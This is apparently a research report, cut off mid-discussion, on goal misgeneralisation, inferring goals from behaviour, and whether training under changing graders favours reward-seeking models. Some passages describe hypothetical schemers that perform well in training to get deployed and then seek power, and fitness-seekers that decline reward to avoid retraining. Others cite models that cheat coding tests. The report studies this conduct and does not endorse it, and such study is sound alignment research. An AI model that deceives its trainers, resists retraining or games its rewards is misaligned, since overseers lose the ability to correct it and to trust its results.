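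They call this goal misgeneralisation. In new circumstances, the policy keeps its skills but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. Their formal definition requires the policy to earn low reward while behaving more like an agent pursuing some reward than like a fixed rule. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition doesn't specify how low the reward must be. The definition also classifies policies only by their behaviour, so "goal" here means less than it does in a goal claim.

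Their best-known example is the agent that ran to the right end of the level after the coin had moved. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the result needs a baseline. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could be due to skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

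The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall instead of to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, a part of the training algorithm that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic and the policy had learned different things, so even knowing what the critic valued would not have been enough to predict what the policy did.

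Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why training can fail when levels that reveal the difference between the proxy and the intended objective are rare. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and pursuing the proxy reduces true reward in only 1% of levels. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop at that policy. A policy can therefore have low average regret even if it ignores the intended objective whenever that objective conflicts with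 the proxy.

They propose minimising the regret on the worst level instead. A policy with regret of at most 0.01 on every level does nearly as well as possible on any mixture of those levels. This guarantee is much stronger, but it is still about the policy's performance.

The experiments used three kinds of maze. In the first, a mouse earned reward for reaching cheese, which was usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third was another version of keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of revealing levels, such as those with the cheese away from the corner, from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random, produced goal misgeneralisation until the share reached about 10% in the corner and key mazes and 1% in the dish maze.

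The regret-based methods repeatedly trained the mouse on levels where it seemed to fall furthest short of the best possible return. In the corner maze, every version succeeded when 1% of levels were revealing. The most flexible version succeeded in all three mazes even at 0.001% when it was given exact calculations of the best possible return. When it estimated that return from past attempts instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the key maze.

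A mouse that misses the cheese might simply be lost, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues made two further checks. They found that the mice still earned high returns on ordinary levels. They also rescored the same policies on revealing levels with a reward that training had never used, such as 1 point for reaching the corner, and found that policies that had done badly at reaching the cheese scored well. In the key maze, they counted the keys the mouse was carrying, because more than three suggested that it was collecting too many.

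These checks show that the failing mice could find their way to the corner and usually went there. Walls filled about a quarter of the squares at random, so a mouse that moved up and left without regard to the walls would often have got stuck. The mice must have responded to the layout of each maze, but they could have done so without predicting any reward in the corner.

### Three graders that share a bias

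When graders keep changing, a behaviour that they all happen to reward can outlast the behaviours their designers intended. Suppose three graders score a chatbot's answers in turn. The first rewards accuracy, the second tone and the third brevity. All three also give slightly higher scores to confident phrasing, which their designers did not intend.

Developers often penalise a model for drifting from its starting policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty. The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 0.1, a reward bonus of 0.11 for a feature roughly triples the odds that a response has it, and a bonus of 0.18 multiplies those odds by about six.

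Suppose the accuracy grader pays 0.18 for showing the working, and the tone grader pays 0.18 for a friendly opening. The brevity grader takes off 0.18 for each. Every grader pays 0.11 for confident phrasing. If each feature starts in 20% of answers, independently of the others, and each stage reaches the best policy, the percentages change as follows:

| Feature | Start | After accuracy | After tone | After brevity |
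|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the working | 20% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Friendly opening | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Confident phrasing | 20% | 43% | 69% | 87% |

Confident phrasing had the smallest bonus, but it is the only feature that ends up more common than it began.

Real graders do have this bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, and all scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy in ranking it above a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. A grader that checks only the final answer might ignore phrasing, but it doesn't discourage overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several reward schemes on small language models, and rewarding correctness alone produced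 the most overconfidence.

However, a grader's bias does not always pass to the policy. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested, and the Llama model's expressed confidence did not change. When they added a length penalty, its answers became shorter and more confident, and they became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The answers may have become more confident partly because hedges take up words.

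The closest experiment on successive rewards involves simpler agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Most had one target in the first stage of training and another in the second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Agents continued to favour features of their first target after training on the second. If both targets had the same colour, agents became more attracted to that colour and learned to favour the second target's new shape much less than agents trained only on that target.

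Confident phrasing is like the shared colour in this experiment, because each new grader reinforces it. The comparison is loose, since the agents were small image-processing networks trained in at most two stages.

Whether the model's confident phrasing counts as goal misgeneralisation depends on the current grader. As long as every grader rewards the phrasing, the fault is in the reward. If a later grader penalises unjustified confidence and a frozen copy of the model still sounds certain, the copy resembles the agent that ran past the coin. The weights are the same in both cases, so the change in diagnosis can't come from a change in the model's goals.

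### What "it learned the proxy" leaves open

Suppose the chatbot also sounds certain when it is guessing. Then its phrasing doesn't simply reflect how sure it is, but at least three explanations remain. It may have a habit of using words such as "certainly" in answers. It may have the goal of sounding confident, and choose whatever wording it expects to have that effect. Or its goal may be approval, and it sounds confident because it expects graders to like that.

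A form that asks for confidence on a scale from 1 (certain) to 5 (guessing) could help distinguish a habit of giving high numbers from a goal of sounding confident. The habit would produce a 5 and the goal a 1, but a more elaborate habit, such as picking whichever number is labeled "certain", would also produce a 1. The researchers would have to change what the model believes its graders like to test whether it is seeking their approval.

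A test can rule out a candidate goal only if the model's behaviour differs from what that goal predicts. Moving the coin counted against "reach the coin", and opening the wall counted against "stop at the wall". Both results were consistent with "go right", but also with "get away from the starting point". Starting the agent at the right-hand end would distinguish these two goals, as long as it could still run and jump competently to the left. Even the evidence against "reach the coin" depends on the agent having been able to recognise the coin, and a more sophisticated agent might have wanted reward but expected to find it on the right.

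The results also apply only to the inputs tested. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one policy from each training set-up for the corner maze on 122 versions of a single maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some policies had blind spots, which were positions where they failed to reach the cheese reliably despite doing well in others.

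## Can a goal be inferred from behaviour alone?

Researchers can use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer the reward that best explains a model's behaviour across many situations. The method needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an agent with a given reward acts, for example that it always takes the best action. Usually several rewards fit the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that how much this matters depends on what the reward is used for. Developers who want a robot to copy a skilled driver can use any reward that produces the same driving, but someone who wants to know the driver's motives needs the right one.

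### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose an agent in state *s* can stay there for a reward of 0 or go to a goal for a reward of 1, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, so the agent does best to go at once. Now give each state a number, called its potential, and change the reward for every move as follows:

new reward = old reward + 0.9 × potential of next state − potential of current state

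Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the goal's potential must be 0. If the potential of *s* is 5, the reward for staying becomes 0 + 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, and the reward for going becomes 1 + 0 − 5 = −4.

| Plan | Original return | New return |
|---|---|---|
| Go at once | 1 | −4 |
| Stay one step, then go | 0.9 | −4.1 |
| Stay forever | 0 | −5 |

Every return from *s* falls by 5, so going at once is still best. The same happens with any potentials, because the amount a state adds when the agent enters it cancels the amount it subtracts when the agent leaves, so only the starting state's potential remains. An observer who inferred the new reward would conclude that reaching the goal is eight times as unpleasant as a step of waiting, and that the agent goes there only to end the waiting.

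Theorists call this change potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which changes to a reward leave behaviour the same. One of its theorems covers agents that usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer when the mistakes would lose them more reward. Under both rewards above, going at once is worth 0.1 more than staying for a step. If that gap makes such an agent 2.7 times as likely to go as to stay, it goes 73% of the time in both cases.

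For such agents, behaviour determines the reward except for potential shaping and one other kind of change, which moves reward between an action's possible results without changing the average. If an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, a reward of 1 for either room produces the same behaviour as 100 for red and −98 for blue.

An observer learns less from a perfectly optimal agent, which would also go at once if the rewards were 100 for going and 9 for staying. Those rewards would change the error-prone agent's behaviour. It would almost never stay, because the gap would be 1 instead of 0.1. An observer who knows how error-prone the agent is can therefore infer the size of the gap from its mistakes.

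Similar results hold in other settings. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers rewards that depend only on the current state and action, where the only remaining ambiguity is potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour does not determine the rewards for anything the policy never encounters.

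This ambiguity does no harm while the environment stays the same, since the same actions are best under every candidate reward. But if the action above starts leading only to the blue room, it earns 1 under one candidate and −98 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action's effects change, its rewards under the candidates can differ by any amount, as long as the reward can depend on the next state.

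An observer who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict its behaviour in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical system that correctly predicts, in training, that one treatment helps 40% of patients and a second helps 60%. Then every patient starts taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. One causal theory that fits all the training data implies that the first treatment now helps 20% and the second 80%. Another theory that fits equally well implies that the first helps 80% and the second 40%. The system's past choices don't show which theory it has learned, so an observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

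Trying to learn the behavioural model along with the reward creates a further problem, because an agent that always takes the best action for a reward behaves exactly like one that always takes the worst action for the negative of that reward. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring the simplest overall explanation doesn't eliminate degenerate answers.

### Testing the agent in new environments

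*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how an observer can narrow down the rewards an agent might be pursuing by choosing its environments. In the paper's example, an agent always takes the shortest route to square *x*, and from some starting points the route passes through square *y*. The observer can't tell from this whether only *x* is rewarding or *y* is too, but can settle the question by moving the walls. If the agent chooses *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11 steps away, the observer also learns something about their relative value.

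An observer with complete control over the environment needs few experiments. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its state or move to the other one in the pair. Each experiment eliminates half the remaining candidates for the best state. The observer finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The odds at which it is indifferent give the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1. With eight states, three experiments find the best, three find the worst, and seven more give all the other values to within 0.01.

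Observing behaviour in a single environment gives much poorer estimates of the reward. In simulated mazes with rewards from 0 to 10, even the best single-maze estimate was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

Two rewards that differ only in scale or by a constant still can't be told apart, but Amin and Singh regard these as the same incentives in different units. No experiment can rule out a constant reward either, because an agent that is indifferent to everything may do anything. A simple habit can look like indifference. If "stay" is always the first button and the agent always presses the first button, it will seem to prefer whichever state it is in, and only a constant reward fits those choices.

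The method also assumes that the reward depends only on the state the agent enters. Suppose the observer adds a new room with one door to the goal and another to an empty room worth 0. If reaching the goal always earned −4, the agent would choose the empty room, so choosing the goal would rule out that reward. But if the reward can also depend on the state the agent leaves, reaching the goal could earn −4 from *s* and 1 from the new room. Potential shaping gives these values if the new rooms have a potential of 0, and the agent would then choose the goal, as it would under the original reward. No choice of environments can distinguish the two rewards if the discount factor stays the same.

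*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* doubts that language models meet the method's other assumptions, which are that they maximise a utility function optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments. In its experiments, a model's navigation got worse as grids grew larger and more cluttered. The model might therefore fail to reach a square because the route was too difficult, not because it had some other goal.

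### Does a changing reward supply the variation?

Amin and Singh keep the agent and its reward fixed while the environment varies. When developers replace the grader during training, the environment may stay the same while the policy changes. Someone who compares the policies from before and after the replacement is comparing two different agents, and learns mainly about the update rule.

Suppose a policy has a single weight θ and writes a short patch with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Each update adds the following to θ:

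0.1 × p(1 − p) × (reward for short − reward for long)

If p rises from 0.500 to 0.505, θ has risen from 0 to 0.02, so short patches must have earned 0.8 more than long ones. If p falls after the next update, the reward has started to favour long patches. The observer can therefore recover a changing reward from the sequence of policies, even though each policy has no goal and only chooses between short and long patches at random, with probabilities set by p.

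Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, use the same idea to recover a reward from the policies produced during learning. They assume the learner's weights follow the gradient, the direction that raises reward fastest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes a specific gradient method and a known learning rate. The rate matters because, in the example, an observer who believed it was 0.2 would infer a difference of 0.4 instead of 0.8.

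Without assumptions like these, low regret reveals little about the reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a learner that always takes the same action. It has no regret if only that action is rewarded, and none if every action is rewarded equally, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour which reward is the true one. The observer can still identify good actions by assuming that only the learner's latest action is rewarded. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the regret from acting on this assumption is at most 1 more than the learner's own. But the inferred preference changes every time the learner does something different.

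An observer can recover more of the reward by assuming that the learner takes actions it estimates to be better more often, according to a known formula, and that its estimates converge to the true reward. The relative frequency of any two actions then shows how much better one is than the other.

*Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (Cha, 2025) addresses objectives that change, such as a hospital's priorities in allocating beds. An observer sees each allocation and its constraints, and estimates how much weight the hospital currently gives to considerations such as cost and fairness. Over T decisions, the estimator's dynamic regret grows no faster than √T(1 + V), where V is the total change in the weights.

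This regret measures the observer's errors, not the hospital's. The bound also doesn't show that the hospital has such priorities, because Cha assumes that each decision, apart from noise, is the best one for some set of weights in a known problem. Showing that only one set fits requires separate conditions. Even then, small errors in the observed decisions can cause large errors in the estimated weights.

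Such a method might track the reviewer's preference for short patches very well when applied to successive versions of the coding model. It could do the same for the weighted coin, because it assumes that each patch reflects a choice based on some set of weights.

### Acting as if

Decision theorists face a version of this problem. A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, the agent acts as if it assigned probabilities and utilities to outcomes and maximised expected utility. One such condition rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg reject the common view that these theorems explain what beliefs and utilities are.

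Lyle Zynda objects in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that the same preferences also fit beliefs that break the laws of probability. Suppose an agent values a bet at its probability times the prize. We could also say that the agent's degree of belief is the square of the probability, and that it values a bet at the square root of that belief times the prize. Its choices are the same on either description. But for a fair coin, the squared beliefs in heads and tails are 0.25 each, which add up to 0.5 instead of 1. The agent's choices don't show which of these beliefs, if either, it has.

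*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft by Edward Elliott, examines when two descriptions of an agent attribute different psychologies to it and when they differ only in notation, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Potential shaping raises the same question, because being drawn to a goal and trying to escape an unpleasant wait sound like different motives but can produce the same behaviour.

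It is even easier to act as if one maximised some reward, because any fixed rule maximises a reward that is 1 for following the rule and 0 for breaking it. The lookup table of patches and the rule for choosing levers both act this way, although neither contains a prediction of what its actions will cause.

Some philosophers reply that having a goal is just a matter of behaving in the right pattern. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes this view, called interpretationism, as the claim that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions roughly if and only if we can explain its behaviour well by attributing them to it and assuming it is rational. Daniel Dennett, one of the view's main defenders, wrote in 1981 that a system we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). *Does ChatGPT Have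 a Mind?* calls interpretationism the most radical of the views it considers.

An interpretationist can say that the original and shaped rewards describe the same goal if they predict the same behaviour in every situation. On this view, there is no hidden fact for an observer to miss. But a training record is still not enough to attribute a goal, because the goal also depends on how the system would behave in situations the record doesn't cover.

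An interpretationist could also accept that a training run wants reward, since the patches gradually come to suit each new grader, but deny that the frozen model does.

A pattern of behaviour is not enough to show that a model has a goal, but both views give researchers a reason to freeze a model's weights and tell it about a new grader.

### Can researchers measure goal-directedness?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number. The method starts with a candidate goal and predicts how agents at every level of competence would pursue it, assuming their behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best of these predictions fits the observed behaviour than a random guess does.

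In one example, a mouse can move left or right, and cheese lies on one side. If the mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average natural logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the measure doesn't distinguish pursuit from avoidance.

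The wrong goal can still get a high score. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies on a grid where the goal covered one to four squares. As the goal grew, the score for the true reward fell, because more policies do well when the goal is large. But the policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one still predicted their behaviour well.

The paper also proves a theorem that makes the measure unsuitable for identifying reward-seeking. If an agent's choices are related to an outcome only through some intermediate variables, the measure is at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. Suppose the reviewer's score depends only on the task and the patch. Then some goal concerning tasks and patches must predict the coding model's behaviour at least as well as any goal concerning the reviewer's scores. The measure therefore can't favour the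 hypothesis that the model wants a high score over the hypothesis that it wants certain kinds of patches for certain kinds of tasks.

Comparing behaviour with the best route to a goal can also miss a preference. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a language model could reach a goal square by either of two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. It collected the key 67% of the time. But the share of its moves that were optimal was similar with the key present (76%) and without it (74%), because both routes count as optimal.

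Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none may behave just like a mouse wandering at random. This is a weak objection to MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which gives both mice a score of 0. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as how much evidence of a goal the behaviour provides, and behaviour in a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

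Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Swapping the cheese for bread could separate wanting cheese from wanting relief from hunger, but finer distinctions would remain. They also describe two mice whose best moves depend on each other, which a measure built for one agent handles badly. They raise similar doubts about finding goals in a network's internal states.

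Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits the framework used to model it, not a property of the system. MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this. Their measure depends on which variables researchers choose, and any policy that never randomises gets the maximum score for the goal of taking its own actions. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if they differ in an early move that leads them to different places. But once researchers have specified the candidate goal, the variables and the environment, others can check the calculation. The score then objectively measures how well a hypothesis predicts behaviour, which is useful even if the hypothesis is not the true explanation. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions explicitly.

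A related quantity measures how much a particular situation could reveal about a goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) developed it for people using AI assistants, but the calculation also works for the coding model. Suppose the model is equally likely to want reward or short patches. While the reviewer favours short patches, both goals produce the same behaviour, so watching the model reveals nothing about which goal it has. Once the documentation states a preference for long patches, a single patch from a competent model provides the one bit of information needed to tell the two goals apart. But the calculation assumes that one of the listed goals produced the patch, so an observer who relied on it would mistake a habit of following documentation for a desire for reward.

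## Does training on changing rewards favour models that seek reward?

Convergence and regret theorems don't imply that training produces a model that seeks reward, but Christiano argued that selection for high scores might still favour one. If developers keep replacing the grader, habits that scored well with the old grader may score badly with the new one, while a reward-seeking model can try to adapt at once. The argument is weaker if models that don't seek reward could earn just as much of it.

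### Three ways to earn full marks

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) states the argument in its general form. It treats a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, computations that influence the model's actions in some contexts. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions. A pattern is fit if the actions it causes in training help it keep its influence once the model is in use.

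Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests, some of them faulty, and for pleasing a reward model. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something else closely tied to being selected. For example, it might want to keep its influence over the model, and turn down reward that would prompt the developers to retrain the model. A schemer wants something that being selected makes possible. A schemer that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run scores well in training so that the developers will deploy it, then seeks power. A kludge is a bundle of narrower motives, such as passing correct tests, satisfying faulty tests and writing comments the reward model likes. Some of these may simply be habits.

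All three can choose the highest-scoring action in every episode, so reward alone can't favour one over the others. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" only to predict what a model does, without claiming that anything inside it resembles a motive. A model may therefore be a reward-seeker in their sense without meeting the requirements for a claim about its goals.

Other factors must determine which family training produces, and they favour different ones. Every task may strengthen a single goal that applies everywhere, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are far more long-term goals that would make a model scheme than kinds of fitness-seeking, which favours schemers. Speed favours habits, which are quicker to compute than either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that a schemer needs a way to recognise when reward no longer serves its long-term goal. If training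 never exercises that ability, it may weaken, leaving a fitness-seeker. The order of events can matter too, because a model penalised early for one kind of cheating may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward.

Changing the reward function matters mainly for kludges, models that combine many narrow motives. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that a kludge does badly in new situations, where it has no suitable motive yet, and that training then strengthens more general motives. But they note that developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one motive for each would be enough. The case for expecting reward-seeking is therefore stronger if developers keep introducing new reward functions.

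Evidence from current models doesn't settle which family is right. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes their misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. Some people who read the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model produced late in its training thought the model was a simple reward-seeker, but *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* says "we can't tell what it is".

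### The comparison with evolution

Turner's objection uses the same example as *Utility ≠ Reward*. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet few people try to maximise the number of copies of their genes. Turner also notes that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it. The agent that ran past the coin is an example.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes this account of evolution in a reply. It argues that it is technically wrong to say evolution optimised people for genetic fitness. On this view, selection favours particular traits, such as a liking for sweet food, and fitness measures how strongly it does so, so people are not a case of evolution selecting for one thing and getting another. But by the same reasoning, reward would measure how strongly training reinforces a behaviour and would not be what training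 selects for, which supports Turner's conclusion.

Another reply is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly make them want it. A language model, by contrast, already knows about graders when reinforcement learning begins. This difference is real, but having the concept may not be enough to create the desire. People have long understood the idea of having many grandchildren, and most don't plan their lives around it.

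The evolution example shows that being selected for reward doesn't imply seeking reward, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely. Turner's original essay mentions one way it could arise. If a model trains on both mazes and sonnets, both tasks can reinforce thinking about reward, while only one of them reinforces any given specialised habit. Turner adds that this training selects just as strongly for models that simply do the rewarded activities. Whether thinking about reward comes to dominate therefore depends on how quickly the model learns it compared with the specialised habits.

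### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a blog post from March 2026, turns that question into equations. It divides a model's attempts at a task into two types. In a reward-seeking attempt, the model reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning. In every other attempt it relies on local skill, meaning whatever it has learned about doing well in that environment without thinking about reward. If s is the share of reward-seeking attempts, R their average score and L the average score of the rest, then

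expected reward = s × R + (1 − s) × L

With s at 1%, R at 0.7 and L at 0.3, the expected reward is 0.304.

Training changes all three quantities. The share s grows while R is above L and shrinks while R is below L. Each skill improves faster the more the model uses it. Either can eventually reach a perfect score, so the model never has to seek reward to do well.

A rare strategy is at a disadvantage for two reasons. First, the log-odds of s, log(s/(1 − s)), change at a rate proportional to s(1 − s)(R − L), so for the same gap in scores they change about 25 times more slowly at a share of 1% than at 50%. Second, at a share of 1%, the other 99% of attempts are improving the local skill. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins only if it starts with a much higher score and the local skill improves slowly, or if the reward-seeking skill improves fast enough to overtake the local one.

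Adding environments can reverse the outcome if reward-seeking transfers between them more than local skills do. Suppose that when the model becomes more inclined to think about the grader in one environment, half of that change carries over to each of the others, while local skills don't carry over at all. With 21 similar environments, the inclination grows 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 11 times as fast as with one, but each local skill improves no faster than before. Above a critical number of environments, reward-seeking takes over before the local skills catch up.

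The critical number of environments is larger when reward-seeking starts out rarer, and plotting one against the other on logarithmic scales gives a nearly straight line. This is probably because, in the equations, the growth rate of s is proportional to s² while s is small. If R stays fixed, a tenth of the starting share therefore requires roughly ten times as many environments.

This result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage in score, either from the start or by improving faster, and that it transfers between environments at least as well as local skills do. A commenter on the post questions the second assumption, pointing out that arithmetic is useful almost everywhere and isn't reward-seeking. Another suggests adding a penalty for thinking about reward, since a model that needs the local skill anyway may gain nothing by also thinking about the grader. The post itself calls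 it unrealistic to assume that local skill never helps reward-seeking attempts, and dropping that assumption would make reward-seeking more likely.

Equations of this type have had some success predicting the behaviour of real language models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how common a behaviour will become from the share of attempts that show it before reinforcement learning, its advantage in score, and one constant fitted on a single run. Across 318 runs, a version of the equation for reward predicted gains that had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a prediction based only on how often the starting model could succeed within several tries. The equation also forecast whether unwanted habits, such as needless formatting, would grow or shrink when the developers changed the reward. However, if two motives produce the same text,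 graders can't score the difference between them the way they can score needless formatting.

A single share may also be the wrong thing to track, because a model could seek reward on some tasks and rely on local skill on others. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a comparable split between two styles of reasoning that a model had learned before reinforcement learning, each suited to one type of problem. Training taught the model to use each style where it worked best, so when one type made up 50%, 75% or 90% of the training problems, the matching style appeared in about the same proportion of answers.

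*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) provides a partial test of whether varied environments make reward-seeking general. It describes training two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding environments that offered many ways to cheat. The models also cheated in new settings, but only some of the time, and they sometimes did not take shortcuts that the researchers found obvious. This is some evidence against a general desire for reward, although the models may not have noticed those shortcuts.

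### When the grader keeps changing

*Physics of RL* trains on all environments at once, with fixed rewards. The following extension to successive graders is original to this report.

Suppose reward-seeking attempts always score R = 0.7, because the model can work out roughly what any grader rewards. Attempts that rely on local skill score L, which falls to 0.3 whenever a new grader arrives, then climbs steadily to 0.9 over 100 updates and stays there. The share of reward-seeking, s, follows replicator dynamics, a rule from biology under which a strategy's share grows with its advantage in score. Each update changes the log-odds of s by k(R − L), where k is a constant.

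Local skill averages 0.6 during the first 100 updates, so reward-seeking leads by 0.1 on average and builds up a total lead of 10. After that it trails by 0.2 per update, and the lead is gone in another 50. Reward-seeking therefore gains if graders change more often than every 150 updates and loses if they change less often. With k at 0.1 and a starting share of 1%, the results are:

| Updates per grader | Total lead per grader | Share after 600 updates |
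|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 10 | 80% |
| 150 | 0 | 1% |
| 200 | −10 | 0.05% |

The equation in *Physics of RL* has an extra factor of s(1 − s). Using it here would leave the threshold at 150, because the factor changes how fast the share moves but not its direction. A rare strategy would take much longer to spread, though. If the share moves at the same speed under both rules when s is 50%, and a new grader arrives every 100 updates, going from 1% to 50% takes about 27 graders with the extra factor and 5 under replicator dynamics.

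The calculation also assumes that local skill improves at the same rate however rarely the model uses it. If it improves only in proportion to use, as in the toy model, reward-seeking slows its improvement. When a quarter of attempts seek reward, local skill needs 133 updates to reach 0.9, and the threshold rises to 200 updates. With a new grader every 200 updates, reward-seeking would then die out if its starting share were below about 25% and spread if it were above that.

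### Skills that carry over

The figure of 150 depends heavily on how much a change of grader reduces local skill. If the skill falls only to 0.5 and then rises at the same rate, reward-seeking gains only when graders last fewer than 67 updates. If the skill never falls below 0.7, reward-seeking never gains.

Many skills should remain useful when the grader changes. For example, a patch that fixes a bug will pass most tests and satisfy most reviewers. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a method for training models on open-ended questions, including medical ones, gave substantial gains whether a Qwen or a Mistral model graded the final answers. But those two graders probably used similar standards, and fewer skills would remain useful if a new grader reversed the old one's preferences.

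Habits can also carry over to situations where they do harm. Reflection AI trained a model on tasks in which it had to ask users for missing information, and the model began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. The developers had to add penalties to stop it. A model with a habit like this loses more reward when the grader changes, which favours models that seek reward.

A general skill can transfer as widely as the toy model assumes reward-seeking does. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works. In some puzzles, the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will open it. After reinforcement learning, 53 of 210 models had learned to switch tools on all nine rules tested, 138 on none, and 19 on some.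 One model learned to switch on a rule where it had never tried the alternative during reinforcement learning. A model could succeed by following "if the usual tool fails, try the other one", without considering the reward. A coding model might learn a similar rule for new graders, such as "follow the style guide in the project's documentation".

### Can the model tell what the new grader wants?

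A reward-seeking model has an advantage after a change only if it can find out what has changed. If its attempts scored 0.5 instead of 0.7, the threshold would again fall to 67 updates, and at 0.3 reward-seeking would never gain. At 0.8 the threshold would rise to 300 updates, and at 0.9 or more reward-seeking would gain at any interval.

Many real changes in reward don't appear in the prompt. Reflection AI collected new human ratings every two weeks and used them to recalibrate its reward model. As the trained model improved, raters came to care less about how fully an answer covered the question and more about whether it stayed focused. A model that sees only the user's question can guess what raters generally like, but it can't tell how much they currently value coverage and focus. If it made the same guess every time, it would behave much like a model with a fixed habit.

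The closest experiment so far is in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025), which trained small networks to label handwritten characters 0 or 1. Each prompt included a labelled example of the same character. The researchers varied how often the correct label for each character flipped during training and how often the example's label was right. They then tested the networks on prompts whose examples contradicted the current labels, to see whether the networks followed the prompt or what they had stored in their weights.

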